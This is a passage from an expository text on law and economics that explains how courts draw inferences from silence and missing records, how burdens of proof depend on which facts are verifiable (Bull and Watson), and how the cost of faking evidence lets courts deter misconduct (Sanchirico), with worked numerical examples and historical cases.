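Of the 50 plaintiffs with true claims, 15 prove them and 35 cannot. Of the 50 defendants who face false claims, 40 disprove them and 10 cannot. The judge hears no evidence in 45 cases, and the claim is true in 35 of them, or about 78 percent. In odds form,

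odds after silence = [(1 − 0.3) ÷ (1 − 0.8)] × 1 = 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5

Neither party has presented evidence, but the silence counts against the defendant, who was more likely to have had some. If both parties had been equally likely to have evidence, the judge could infer nothing from their silence.

The same reasoning applies to amounts. Suppose the plaintiff's loss is equally likely to be zero, $50,000 or $100,000. Whatever the loss, the plaintiff can prove it with probability 0.3 and the defendant with probability 0.8. The probability that both stay silent is then 0.2 if the loss is zero, 0.2 if it is $50,000 and 0.7 if it is $100,000. An arbitrator who awards his best estimate of the loss should weight the amounts by these probabilities and award about $73,000 after silence. Silence is unlikely when the loss is $50,000 because a defendant who could prove that loss would do so to avoid paying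 $73,000. If the defendant's chance of having proof fell to 0.3, the award after silence would fall to $50,000. Shin set out to answer how the arbitrator's rule changes with the quality of the parties' information.

### From inference to a burden of proof

In the yes-or-no example, a judge who rules for the plaintiff after silence is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, while one who rules for the defendant is wrong in 35. This supports the maxim on special access without a comparison of litigation costs.

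A judge who has not announced a rule may end up in the worse of two equilibria. Suppose presenting evidence has a small cost and everyone expects the defendant to win if nobody presents any. Defendants who could disprove a claim then stay silent, because they win anyway. The judge hears no evidence in 85 cases, the 35 true claims without proof and all 50 false ones. Only 41 percent of these claims are true, so she is right to rule for the defendant, which produces 35 errors. If everyone expects the plaintiff to win instead, plaintiffs with proof stay silent, 83 percent of the claims with no evidence on either side are true, and she is right to rule for the plaintiff, which produces 10 errors. Announcing that the defendant has the burden of proof selects the second equilibrium.

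These two equilibria depend on a judge who follows the balance of probabilities exactly and on parties who can predict her ruling. Shin's arbitrator sets an amount, so almost any favorable evidence is worth presenting if it is cheap enough. Parties who are unsure how a judge will rule have the same incentive. In those cases the burden has less effect on what the parties present, but one of them still has to lose when neither presents anything.

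The starting odds can also outweigh a large difference in access, as they did in the cost calculation. If one in ten heaters that burn somebody is defective, as assumed earlier, and the other probabilities stay the same, then 10 of every 100 claims are true and 7 of those lack proof. Of the 90 false claims, 18 lack disproof. Silence therefore raises the probability of a defect from 10 percent to 28 percent, which counts substantially against the maker but is not enough for the user to win. Ruling for the maker after silence produces 7 errors, while ruling for the user produces 18. The maker's silence would lose it the case only if it had disproof of more than 92 percent of false claims.

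A court rarely knows these probabilities, though if it knows that large manufacturers usually test their heaters, it can make a rough guess about this one. The calculation also treats the maker's chance of having evidence as fixed, although the maker decides whether to run the test. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, later used the ability to assign the burden in this way to argue for letting the parties, not the arbitrator, gather the evidence.

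### Choosing not to know

Suppose everyone can see whether a maker has tested its heater, but only the maker sees the score. A maker that tests and stays silent gets the price of the worst heater, so it publishes its score. Before testing, it expects a price of $5.5 million. A maker that has not tested also gets $5.5 million, because buyers have no reason to think its heater better or worse than average. Testing costs money and doesn't raise the expected price, so the maker doesn't test.

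Testing its products can leave a maker worse off in a lawsuit. Suppose a burned user is owed $100,000 if her heater is defective, and the judge draws an inference from silence only against makers she knows have tested. If the maker never tested, the probability of a defect is 10 percent, which is too low for the user to win, so the maker pays nothing. If the maker tested and found a defect, it loses whether or not it produces the record. Testing therefore costs the maker an average of $10,000 per burned user, plus the cost of the tests.

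Secret testing has the opposite effect. If buyers assumed that nobody tested, a maker could test quietly and publish only a score of 6 or more. Half of the scores are that high and they average 8, so the test would be worth $1.25 million to the maker on average. Other makers would do the same, and buyers would become suspicious of silence. Once everyone tests, a maker without a certificate gets $1 million for its heater, so makers would pay up to $4.5 million for a test that does not improve the product.

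Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) compared voluntary with compulsory disclosure in a model of this choice. Some information is only foreknowledge, like a score that will not change the heater. Other information raises the value of what is for sale, for instance by revealing a loose contact that the maker can fix. Shavell found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and concluded that sellers should have to disclose what they learn. A maker that must publish every score gains nothing on average from foreknowledge, but it will pay up to $1 million for a test that lets it make repairs worth $1 million to buyers.

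Shavell reached a different conclusion about buyers. Suppose a mining company pays for a survey of a farm it may want to buy and finds copper. If it had to tell the farmer, he would raise his price, and the company would have little reason to pay for surveys. Buyers may therefore need to be free to stay silent if anyone is to look for copper.

The conclusion about sellers depends on what they know before they investigate. According to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, compulsory disclosure produces the ideal result if buyer and seller start out equally informed, but if the seller already knows more, it does not, and voluntary disclosure may be better. The heater case illustrates one reason. A maker that privately suspects a fault can sell at the average price without test results. A test would probably confirm the suspicion, and the maker would have to publish the result, so it avoids testing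 even if the fault would be cheap to repair.

Putting the burden of proof on the maker whether or not it tested can remove the advantage of not testing. The maker then pays $100,000 to every burned user if it has no test results, but only to the one in ten whose heater was defective if it has them. Test results therefore save it up to $90,000 per claim on average. The rule works only if the court can commit to it.

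### Missing and destroyed records

Judges used a version of this reasoning long before economists did. In Armory v Delamirie, an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones and would not give them back. The chief justice told the jury to assume that the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them and showed otherwise. A modern lawyer would call this an adverse inference. The missing evidence counted against the goldsmith because he certainly had the stones and could easily have produced them.

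Arbitrators look for similar conditions. *Shifting the Burden of Proof in the Practice of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal* describes how international tribunals may hold a party's silence against it when the silence is inconsistent with its position in the case. The inference concerns evidence the party would have been expected to present, and the party may still win on the rest of the evidence.

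Missing records are harder to interpret, because people lose records by accident as well as destroy them. Suppose 2,000 makers face claims and 200 of them have a record that shows a defect. Five percent of all makers lose their records by accident, and half of the remaining makers with a bad record destroy it. The missing records then include 90 good ones and 105 bad ones, so 54 percent of the makers without a record have a defective heater, which is enough to support a verdict for the user. If 20 percent of makers lose their records by accident, 360 good records and 120 bad ones are missing, and the figure falls to 25 percent, which is not enough.

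Since 2015, under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the party that lost them only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. Without that finding, if the loss harmed the opponent, the judge may order only the measures needed to repair the harm. This protects a party that was merely careless, and it fits the calculation above, since an accidental loss is weak evidence of what the record contained.

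A company has less reason to keep its records if it expects courts to draw no inference from an innocent loss. It can adopt a policy of deleting test records after a year, before anyone sues, for much the same reason that it might decide not to test. Courts can respond by making the company bear the burden of proof whether or not the records survive. A warehouse that returns damaged goods already bears this burden, as does a taxpayer who has not kept the required records.

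In some settings, the decision-maker must by law ignore silence. An American jury may not hold a criminal defendant's refusal to testify against him, and lawyers may keep their clients' confidences even when a court would find them informative. Part of the case for confidentiality resembles Shavell's argument about buyers. Clients would be less willing to ask for advice if they knew that a court could draw conclusions from what they kept between themselves and their lawyers.

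## Which facts can be proved, and by whom?

A party can meet a burden of proof only if its claim, when true, leaves evidence. The heater's maker could always prove a good score because the laboratory issued a certificate for every score. But many true claims leave no evidence. A man who never borrowed money has no document to prove it, and a maker whose laboratory reports only failures has no report on a sound heater.

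Bull and Watson (2004), in *Evidence disclosure and verifiability*, work out which facts a court can act on when the parties choose what to show it. They derive this set of "verifiable" facts from the documents each party holds and its reasons for producing them, whereas economists who study contracts often take the set as given.

### States and documents

In Bull and Watson's model, two people sign a contract and then do business, and the result is called the state. In their main example, the state is whether a debtor has repaid a creditor. Both people know the state, but the court does not. In each state, each person holds certain documents, a term that covers testimony and physical objects as well as papers. Each can show the court all, some or none of them at no cost, but cannot forge any. The court then orders one person to pay the other whatever the contract prescribes for the evidence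 it has seen.

Because the court only moves money between the parties, one party's gain is always the other's loss. A contract could instead penalize both, for example by sending their money to a charity. Bull and Watson leave such penalties out because the parties would agree to cancel the gift and share the money.

| Document | Holder | Exists if the debtor paid? | Exists if he did not? |
|---|---|---|---|
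| Receipt | Debtor | Yes | No |
| Canceled check | Debtor | Yes | No |
| Friend's testimony that he paid | Debtor | Yes | Yes |
| Bank's notice that his check bounced | Creditor | No | Yes |
| Colleague's testimony that he did not pay | Creditor | Yes | Yes |

The friend and the colleague will testify whatever happened. Bull and Watson use the term cheap documents for documents like this testimony, which exist in every state. They resemble what economists call cheap talk, statements that are equally easy to make whether or not they are true. The receipt, the canceled check and the bank's notice are hard evidence, because each exists in only one of the two states.

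A canceled check is positive evidence that the debtor paid, and his failure to show one is negative evidence that he did not. Positive evidence is stronger, because the check rules out nonpayment whatever the debtor's reasons for showing it. Failure to show a check suggests nonpayment only if he would have shown one if he had it.

### When a court can treat two states differently

In Bull and Watson's model, a player can positively prove state a against state b only if he holds at least one document in a that he lacks in b. Their main theorem is that a player can receive more in a than in b only if he can positively prove a against b, or his opponent can positively prove b against a. If this condition holds for every pair of states that the parties want to treat differently, some contract achieves the payments they want.

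In the simplest case there is one document, a report that the maker's laboratory writes only when a heater fails, and the maker has the sole copy. Suppose the user should receive $100,000 if the heater is defective and nothing if it is sound. The maker of a sound heater has no report to produce, and the maker of a defective one can withhold its report and pay the same amount. So no rule can make the maker pay more for a defective heater than for a sound one. A court could reward the maker for producing the report, but if it charged the maker for the contents, the maker would withhold it.

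When both sides have evidence, the argument relies on each side's ability to imitate what it would show if the facts were different. Suppose the debtor pays in cash and gets no receipt, and the creditor has only her colleague's testimony. The debtor can show the same evidence whether or not he has paid, and so can the creditor. Suppose also that the contract makes the debtor pay $500 when the court sees the evidence a debtor would present if he had paid together with the evidence a creditor would present if she had not been paid. A debtor who has not paid can produce this combination by imitating one who has, so he never loses more than $500. A creditor who has been paid can produce it by imitating one who has not, so a debtor who has paid never loses less than $500. The debtor who has paid therefore does no better in court than the one who has not.

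This argument fails when payments come with receipts, because a dishonest debtor cannot produce one. The contract can then require the debtor to pay unless he shows a receipt.

Bull and Watson also prove that any payments a contract can achieve can be achieved by one that leads both sides to show all their evidence. They consider this result more useful for the mathematics than for practice. Real parties rarely show everything, and in the model they don't need to. The testimony of the friend and the colleague can be left out, and only one of the receipt and the canceled check is needed.

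### What the theorem implies for the burden of proof

A burden of proof can separate true claims from false ones only if the party that bears it could hold positive evidence of its own claim. In the table, both parties could hold such evidence, so either could bear the burden. But if some debtors never send a check, the creditor gets no notice of a bounced check from the bank, and these debtors would escape if she had the burden. If the debtor has it instead, the court can distinguish those who paid from everyone else. If debtors pay in cash without receipts, neither assignment works, because honest debtors would pay twice if they had the burden and dishonest ones would keep the money if creditors had it.

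A party with special access to the facts cannot always prove them, which limits the maxim that it should have to. A maker whose only evidence is failure reports knows exactly which heaters are defective, and the user knows nothing. But failure reports cannot prove a heater sound, so a maker that must do so will lose every case, including those in which it is right. This rule might still be defensible as a form of strict liability, but it does not help the court find out which heaters are defective.

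A court that decides the case later cannot supply a missing test certificate, but the parties or a regulator can arrange for one in advance. If the laboratory must also issue a certificate when a heater passes, the maker can bear the burden of proof because it has positive evidence that the heater is sound, even though it knows no more about the heater than before.

In Hay and Spier's model, both sides hold the same conclusive record, so whichever side is right can prove it. Assigning the burden of proof to either side therefore works, which is why Hay and Spier could choose between the two assignments by comparing costs.

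### The case of the missing license

Bull and Watson's legal example of negative evidence is *State v. Simons* (1845), a decision of the Superior Court of New Hampshire. Simons had sold two glasses of spirits and was charged with selling without a license. The prosecution offered no evidence that he lacked a license, and he did not produce one. Gilchrist upheld the verdict against him.

The usual argument for making a liquor seller produce his license was convenience, as in the Missouri court's example. An Arkansas court gave the same reason in *Hopper v. State* (1857). English judges had reasoned similarly about a carrier caught with game. The statute listed about ten qualifications that would have entitled him to have it, and an informer could hardly disprove them all.

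Gilchrist did not think that inconvenience alone could excuse a prosecutor from producing evidence in a criminal case. He reasoned instead that if Simons had a license, he knew it, could presumably have produced it easily, and would have had a complete defense. The only rational explanation for not producing it was that it did not exist. This inference meets Bull and Watson's condition for negative evidence, because Simons had every reason to show the license if he had one.

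Simons was probably not the only one who could have proved whether he had a license. New Hampshire required the town clerk to record every license before it took effect. If the clerk's book was complete, the absence of Simons's name would have been positive evidence that he had no license. A Massachusetts court had concluded from a similar system of records that the proof was equally accessible to both sides and that the prosecution should supply it. Gilchrist cited that decision but reached the opposite result. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either court's rule, because both would have separated licensed sellers from unlicensed ones. The choice between them depends on cost and on how much a defendant should have to do to defend himself.

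Bull and Watson quote the opinion as suggesting that evidence "need not be of the most direct and positive kind". Gilchrist used those words about a different group of cases, in which prosecutors had to show that an owner had not consented to the use of his property. The license ruling still fits their point without the quotation.

Later judges described the rule more broadly. In *State v. Keggon* (1874), Smith cited *Simons* and three other New Hampshire decisions in its support and noted that the court had once divided equally on the question. He described the rule as covering facts peculiarly within the other party's knowledge. That version could also apply to someone who knows the truth but has no document to show, and Gilchrist's inference would not justify applying it to them.

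### Forcing documents out

The distinction between positive and negative evidence would disappear if each side could force the other to hand over any document. In Bull and Watson's model, that power is equivalent to giving each side copies of the other's documents. The user could then present the maker's failure report herself, and its absence would show that the heater was sound. Two states could be treated differently whenever either side's documents differed between them.

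Discovery is meant to achieve this, but a court cannot fully enforce it. If the user demands the failure report and the maker replies that there is none, the maker may be hiding the report, or it may never have existed. To tell which, the court would have to know whether the heater failed its test, which is the question it is trying to answer.

The court can do better when it knows that a certain kind of document must exist. Suppose a man claims to have paid at least $10,000 in income tax, and everyone who pays tax has a receipt for the amount. The court can order him to show the receipt, and he cannot claim to have none. Similarly, if laboratories had to issue a report on every heater, whatever the result, a maker could not claim to have no report. Bull and Watson point out that the parties could often achieve this in their own contract by penalizing anyone who fails to produce the document.

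Giving the report to an independent laboratory may not help. Bull and Watson's 2002 draft extends the theorem to several parties who can make secret side deals about what to disclose. If the maker can pay the laboratory to keep quiet, the two behave like one party that holds only damaging evidence, and the user is no better off. Bull and Watson acknowledge that side deals are probably harder to make in reality than in the model.

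### Costs and gambles

The model so far assumes that showing a document costs nothing. But a party has no reason to produce a receipt that costs more to find than the loan is worth. Bull (2008), in *Costly Evidence Production and the Limits of Verifiability*, found that such costs sometimes prevent efficient outcomes and sometimes help to bring them about. Because people may have to pay for evidence later, these costs also affect whether they sign a contract at all. In Bull's 2006 draft of the paper, the parties can also settle before the court acts, and evidence costs can enlarge or shrink the set of settlements that a contract can bring about.

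Bond (2006), in *Are cheap talk and hard evidence both needed in the courtroom?*, found a way around the theorem when at least one person dislikes risk. Suppose a worker should pay a customer a fine if he fails to make a part. If he makes it, the customer has the part, but the worker has no evidence either way. Under the theorem, the fine can't be enforced because the customer would hide the part to collect it.

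Bond's contract allows the worker to admit that he did not do the job, though he could say this even if it were false. If the customer shows the part and the worker admits nothing, nobody pays. If the worker admits the failure and the customer shows no part, the worker pays the fine. If there is neither a part nor an admission, the court imposes a gamble that the customer likes less than receiving nothing and the worker likes less than paying the fine. If there is both a part and an admission, the worker pays slightly more than the fine, so the customer never gains by hiding the part. A customer who has the part will therefore show it, and a worker who did not make it will admit it.

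The threat of the gamble fails if the two sides can settle after the court orders it but before they learn the result. The threat also works only if both sides know the truth. If a heater's user does not know whether the thermostat was faulty, and the maker admits nothing, the user cannot be sure whether the maker is lying.

### When the evidence is not conclusive

A receipt that exists only if the debtor paid proves payment. Most evidence only makes a fact more or less likely, and the person who presents it may know more than it shows. Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, found that such evidence can mislead a jury even if everyone reasons correctly.

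Bull and Watson give the example of a man accused of robbing a store at 10:00 p.m. A security video shows him at a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20. He could have driven fast enough to commit the robbery, but the video is probably more likely to exist if he is innocent. They call this the face-value signal. Jurors may also ask what kind of defendant would show such a video. If they believe that mainly guilty defendants would, perhaps after planning their alibis, the video may count against him.

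The paper's numerical example comes from a Massachusetts case. Robitaille fell on the carpeted stairs of a theater and proved that two girls had fallen there a few weeks earlier, when the carpet was loose. She had no evidence that it was still loose when she fell. An appeals court ruled that the trial judge should have excluded the evidence of the earlier accident.

In Bull and Watson's simplified version, the owner is liable if he learned of the loose carpet from an earlier accident and did not repair it. Their invented probabilities imply that out of every 3,100 patrons who fall, 400 have a good claim. All 400 can prove the earlier accident, but so can 300 patrons without a good claim, who fell after the owner had repaired the carpet. At face value, proof of the earlier accident raises the probability of liability from 13 percent to 57 percent.

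Each patron also has an impression of the carpet that she cannot prove. Suppose that 380 of the 400 patrons with good claims noticed it was loose, while 75 of the 300 without good claims wrongly thought it was. The jurors' conclusion then depends on who they think would present evidence of the earlier accident.

| Who the jurors think presents the earlier accident | Good claims | Bad claims | Probability of liability |
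|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who can prove it | 400 | 300 | 57% |
| Only patrons who thought the carpet was loose | 380 | 75 | 84% |
| Only patrons who thought it was firm | 20 | 225 | 8% |

A patron who noticed the loose carpet might fear that jurors hold the last of these beliefs. She would then not mention the earlier accident, which would leave the jurors' estimate of the probability of liability at about 13 percent. A patron who thought the carpet was firm might present the accident because she expects the more favorable belief, that only people who noticed a loose carpet present it. If the jurors do hold that belief, they will put the probability of liability at 84 percent when it is really 8 percent, a larger error than they would have made without the evidence.

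This can happen only if patrons know a lot that they cannot prove. If 320 of the 400 patrons with good claims had noticed the loose carpet, even jurors with the most hostile belief would expect 80 good claims to 225 bad ones, so 26 percent would be good. Presenting the earlier accident would then always help, so everyone would present it and the jurors would know that. In this example, evidence favorable to the patron can mislead once about 92 percent of those with good claims notice the carpet.

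The result also requires people to misjudge one another. In equilibrium, everyone's expectations are correct, so nobody is misled. If there is some chance that favorable evidence will come out anyway, the only equilibrium is for every litigant to present it. Bull and Watson think mistaken expectations are realistic for jurors and litigants who have rarely been to court. A regulator can reduce the problem by telling applicants how it interprets each kind of document.

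Bull and Watson recommend that courts compel disclosure of a document when the court can independently check whether it exists. When a court cannot check, it may do better to exclude evidence that is only mildly informative compared with what the litigant knows privately. Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence already lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. In some cases, a court should admit two documents only together, because jurors who see just one may wrongly take it as a sign that the litigant's private information is unfavorable.

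*The Limits of Verifiability*, by Lizzeri, Lou and Perego (2026), also studies people who know more than their evidence can prove, but in settings where the speaker and the listener share some goals. Tying claims to evidence makes the speaker more credible but prevents her from saying when the evidence is misleading. They find that verifiable evidence improves communication when the two sides' interests conflict strongly and hinders it when their interests are close. In lawsuits, interests usually conflict strongly. A speaker who can also make unverifiable statements can put a misleading document in context. For example, a patron who proves an earlier accident can add that she did not see whether the carpet was loose.

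## Why believe evidence from a party that could fake it?

In Bull and Watson's model, a debtor who has not paid cannot produce a receipt. A real debtor could forge one or persuade a friend to swear he saw the payment, and a heater's maker could backdate a test report. A court that knows this needs some other reason to rely on the parties' evidence.

Unraveling also fails if people can lie. Grossman's apple seller reveals the true number because a vague label would count against him. If he could lie, he would write 100 on every box. Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) also studies information that the decision-maker can verify.

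In *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, Sanchirico (2001) assumes that people lie whenever it benefits them. He finds that a court can still use their evidence to influence how they behave, as long as false evidence costs sufficiently more to produce than true evidence.

### A price for being believed

The idea comes from a 1974 model by the economist Michael Spence, in which employers learn something from a worker's degree because degrees are easier for able workers to earn. Spence's workers cannot choose their ability, but people in Sanchirico's model choose how to behave, and that choice affects how hard it will be for them to produce evidence later.

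In the model, a regulator first announces the fine for each body of evidence that a firm might present, including no evidence at all. The firm then decides how careful to be, and nobody else sees its choice. Finally, the firm attends a hearing and presents whatever evidence leaves it best off, whether true or false.

In the main example, complying with a regulation costs a firm $100,000. A certain presentation to the review board costs $20,000 if the firm has complied and $140,000 if it has not. The regulator fines a firm $130,000 if it does not make the presentation.

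| | Firm complies | Firm does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying | $100,000 | $0 |
| Cost of presenting the evidence | $20,000 | $140,000 |
| Fine for not presenting it | $130,000 | $130,000 |
| What the firm does at the hearing | Presents | Pays the fine |
| Total cost | $120,000 | $130,000 |

Firms therefore comply. The scheme would fail if the evidence cost compliant and noncompliant firms the same amount. If it cost $50, every firm would present it, and if it cost $1 million, every firm would pay the fine. Either way, complying would not save a firm any money at the hearing, so no firm would have a reason to comply.

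The general condition follows from the fact that a careless firm can always present exactly what a careful one would. Let E be the careful firm's evidence. Taking care is worthwhile only if

cost of care + careful firm's cost of E + fine after E ≤ careless firm's cost of E + fine after E

The regulator sees the same evidence from both firms, so the fine is the same on both sides and cancels out:

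careless firm's cost of E − careful firm's cost of E ≥ cost of care

If luck also affects what evidence costs, the condition applies to the average costs. In the example, the difference is $120,000 and care costs $100,000. The condition doesn't include the fine, so a larger fine cannot make up for evidence that is too easy to fake. But the fine still has to be large enough for the scheme to work, because a firm with only $100,000 to lose would never spend $120,000 to comply and prove it.

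### Why lying costs more

Most evidence that courts rely on fits this description. Chance determines who witnesses an accident, and honest witnesses agree because they saw the same event. False witnesses need coaching to stay consistent under cross-examination and may want payment for their time and risk. A party can hire an expert to support almost any view, but if the view contradicts what most experts believe, the search takes longer and the fee is probably higher. A party can also fake documents, photographs and videos at some cost. Sanchirico (2000), in *Games, Information, and Evidence Production*, concludes that a court must weigh the cost of forging a document against what the party has at stake.

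Fear of prosecution for perjury doesn't by itself explain why witnesses tell the truth, because somebody has to prove the perjury in another court, and that court faces the same question about why it should believe the evidence. Prosecutions are also rare, especially over testimony in civil cases. One prosecutor told the legal scholar Lisa Harris that "if perjury were water, the people in civil court would be drowning". Sanchirico therefore treats the risk of a perjury trial as one component of the cost of false evidence.

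### Deterrence without learning the truth

Suppose the regulator raises the fine in the main example from $130,000 to $150,000. A firm that had not complied would now fake the evidence, because faking it costs $140,000, which is less than the fine. The regulator could not tell that firm from a compliant one. Firms would still comply, because complying and presenting genuine evidence costs only $120,000.

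The hearing can even sort firms by compliance cost without revealing those costs to the regulator. Suppose compliance costs some firms $100,000 and others $125,000, and the regulator wants only the first group to comply. Complying saves any firm $120,000 in evidence costs, so it is worthwhile only for the first group. Both groups then make the same presentation, so the regulator cannot tell them apart.

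This differs from the standard economic model of enforcement, which goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. In that model, the state detects offenses with some probability and makes some mistakes. If a crime is worth $10,000 to the offender and the largest possible fine is $100,000, the fine deters him only if

(1 − chance of wrongly clearing the guilty − chance of wrongly convicting the innocent) × $100,000 ≥ $10,000

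The two chances of error therefore cannot add up to more than 90 percent. A state that enforces the law this way needs some ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. In Sanchirico's model, the court needs none, because liars must spend money or effort on their lies before the judge rules.

Learning something at the hearing can still save money. Suppose a fire has destroyed the records of one compliant firm in ten, so presenting evidence costs that firm $140,000 as well. With a fine of $150,000, every firm presents, and compliant firms spend an average of $32,000 on evidence. If the regulator lowers the fine to just under $140,000, the firm that lost its records pays the fine instead, and the average falls to $18,000. That firm loses about as much as before, so the incentive to comply hardly changes. But somebody else can use the money from the fine, whereas the time spent reconstructing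 records would have been wasted. The saving comes from fining a firm that did nothing wrong, and that injustice is not counted as a cost in the model.

### Evidence can be too good

Bull and Watson's receipt is the extreme case, in which the evidence is impossible to fake. Sanchirico doubts that such evidence is common, and quotes the official notes to the US Federal Rules of Evidence: "no class of evidence is free of the possibility of fabrication". Even evidence that nobody would fake may not settle the question before the court. A missing leg proves that the plaintiff was injured, but not whose carelessness caused the injury.

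A regulator that could get perfect evidence would usually do better with something cheaper. Suppose a piece of evidence costs a careful firm $10,000 to present and a careless one $100 million. If taking care costs $100,000, a $100,000 difference is enough to make a firm do it, and the remaining $99.9 million adds nothing. If the evidence could be scaled down proportionally, a version costing the careful firm about $10 and the careless one about $100,010 would be enough.

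Real evidence can rarely be scaled down so neatly, but a case usually consists of many pieces, such as witnesses and documents. Suppose each piece costs careful firms $10,000 and careless ones $100,000. Requiring a second piece makes lying harder but also doubles what careful firms pay, and it is wasted if the first already creates a large enough difference to tell the two apart. Motor vehicle offices ask for a passport and an old license before issuing a new one. Also demanding several witnesses and a DNA test would stop more forgers but would inconvenience every honest driver.

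### How much care to demand

So far the regulator has wanted one particular level of care and looked for the cheapest way to get it. But hearings use up resources, so their cost should also affect how much care the regulator demands. Suppose a person can choose among ten levels of care. Level i costs the person i and leaves others with an expected harm of 25/i. The person can present any amount of evidence e at a cost of (11 − i) × e, so a unit of evidence costs 10 at the lowest level of care and 1 at the highest.

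If enforcement cost nothing, the best level would be 5, where the sum of care and harm is lowest, at 5 + 25/5 = 10.

With hearings, a person at level i who presents e units of evidence pays i + (11 − i) × e for care and evidence together. Moving up one level costs 1 more in care and saves e in evidence. If the court requires less than one unit, he chooses level 1, and if it requires more than one, he chooses level 10. If it requires exactly one, he pays 11 at every level, and the model assumes he chooses the level the court wants. To enforce any level from 2 to 10, the court must therefore require one unit and set a fine of at least 10 for presenting nothing. Level 1 needs no enforcement. The required unit costs 11 − i, which is 6 at level 5 and only 1 at level 10.

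Under random audits, the best level is 4. Suppose an audit costs 10 and always reveals the level of care, and the largest possible fine is 20. Someone who should be at level i can save i − 1 by dropping to level 1, so the expected fine must be at least i − 1. This requires an audit with probability (i − 1)/20, which costs (i − 1)/2 on average.

| Level of care | Care plus harm | Cost of evidence | Total with hearings | Cost of audits | Total with audits |
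|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0 | 0 | 26.0 | 0 | 26.0 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 8 | 19.3 | 1.0 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 10.25 | 7 | 17.25 | 1.5 | 11.75 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 6 | 16.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| 8 | 11.1 | 3 | 14.1 | 3.5 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 1 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 17.0 |

Audits cost more as the required level of care rises, because the temptation to cheat grows and the fine is already as large as it can be. A regulator that relies on audits should therefore require a little less care than it otherwise would. Hearings cost less as the required level rises, because more careful people can prove their care more easily, so a regulator that relies on them should require the highest level. Audits still cost less overall in this example, at 11.75 against 13.5, so it gives no reason to replace them with hearings.

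Sanchirico argues that if litigation relies on costly evidence, care that looks excessive on its own may be efficient once the savings in court are included. This bears on the debate over whether lawsuits make people too careful. Some economists have argued, for example, that doctors order unnecessary tests and treatments to protect themselves from being sued.

The general result is weaker than the example. Demanding more care always lowers the cost of presenting a given body of evidence, because a more careful person can present it at lower cost. But the court may need different evidence to induce the extra care, and that can raise the cost. In the example, one unit is always enough because each level of care costs exactly 1 more than the last.

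Suppose instead that each extra level of care adds more cost than the last, so that level i costs i²/10. The best level without enforcement costs is still 5. But the court now needs more evidence for each higher level, and the cost of that evidence rises from 2.7 at level 2 to 5.5 at level 6 before falling to 1.9 at level 10. With the cost of evidence included, the best level is 4, where care, harm and evidence cost 12.75 in total. This one change reverses the conclusion, so the model gives no general reason to think that what looks like too much care is the right amount.

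### Asking people with less at stake

In the model so far, one person must attend a hearing whether or not anything has gone wrong. Sanchirico's earlier paper adds an observer who can sue, as an injured user can sue a heater's maker. It compares asking the person with the most at stake for information with asking somebody who has less at stake.

Evidence from an interested party can become more expensive as the stakes increase. Any evidence that can make a careless person $11 worse off at the hearing than a careful one can also make him $5 worse off if the court lowers the fine, so creating the smaller difference never costs more and may cost less. An observer whose payment does not depend on his answer has no reason to lie, so the court can ask him what he saw.

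In most lawsuits the plaintiff receives what the defendant pays, so he has a stake in the outcome. The court can still use his testimony to decide which evidence the defendant must present. Suppose that the defendant always has the burden of proof, that a short defense costs an honest defendant $2 and a longer one $13, and that she must pay $13.50 if she does not present the one the court requires. If the court requires the longer defense whenever the plaintiff reports an accident, his report costs her an extra $11. She still presents the defense rather than pay the $13.50, so he receives nothing whatever he reports and gains nothing by lying.

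Relying on observers requires more people to attend more hearings. Sanchirico uses this trade-off to explain a change in English courts. The medieval jury was twelve men from the neighborhood who already knew about the dispute or could look into it. In the thirteenth century, six of them had to be close neighbors. The number fell to four in the fifteenth century and two in the sixteenth, and Parliament abolished the requirement in 1705. By then jurors were supposed to know nothing about the case and to listen to witnesses. Between 1555 and 1565, the courts gained the power to compel witnesses to testify, and perjury became a statutory crime, which made false testimony riskier.

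Sanchirico's explanation is that people's time became more valuable as their work became more productive, which made it more expensive to summon informed neighbors. Courts could not cut that expense without losing information, but they had more room to adjust the evidence they required from the parties themselves. Suppose care costs $10, and the cheapest evidence that can induce it costs careful people $2 and careless people $14. Another kind costs them 50 cents and $8, a difference too small to induce care. If the cost of all evidence doubles, the second kind costs $1 and $16, and the difference is large enough. The court can switch to it, and careful people pay $1 instead of the original $2.

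The dates do not fit this explanation well. Juries stopped supplying the facts by about the sixteenth century, but until at least 1750 English common-law courts did not allow the parties to testify or to present documents they had written themselves. Parliament lifted these restrictions in 1843 and 1851. The restrictions excluded statements that are as easy to make when false as when true, but also the testimony of many honest people who had no other proof. Sanchirico suggests that courts may have responded to higher costs by enforcing the law less, or that disputes moved to the Chancellor's separate court, where parties had more freedom to prove their cases. Both are possible, but a theory that can explain courts admitting the parties' evidence either immediately or after three centuries is hard to test against this history.

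### When fabrication is worth tolerating

A burden of proof can encourage people to invent evidence, because someone whose evidence falls just short of what the court requires has a strong reason to make up the rest. Sanchirico and Triantis (2004) find in *Evidence Arbitrage* that the parties to a contract sometimes would not want to prevent this.

In their example, a buyer sues a seller for breaking a contract. She may have no evidence of the breach, or a low, medium or high amount. Each level of genuine evidence costs her $1 to present, and each level she fabricates costs $2. In the contract, the parties agree on what the court should award for each amount. One schedule awards her about $2 for each level she presents. The other awards about $5 for a high amount and nothing for less, which resembles a burden of proof. The actual awards are slightly lower, so the buyer does not fabricate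 where these figures would let her only break even.

| Genuine evidence | Chance if seller broke the contract | Chance if seller performed | Award and buyer's cost, $2 per level | Award and buyer's cost, $5 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 81.5% | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |
| Low | 20% | 15.5% | $2, $1 | $0, $0 |
| Medium | 20% | 2% | $4, $2 | $5, $4 |
| High | 10% | 1% | $6, $3 | $5, $3 |

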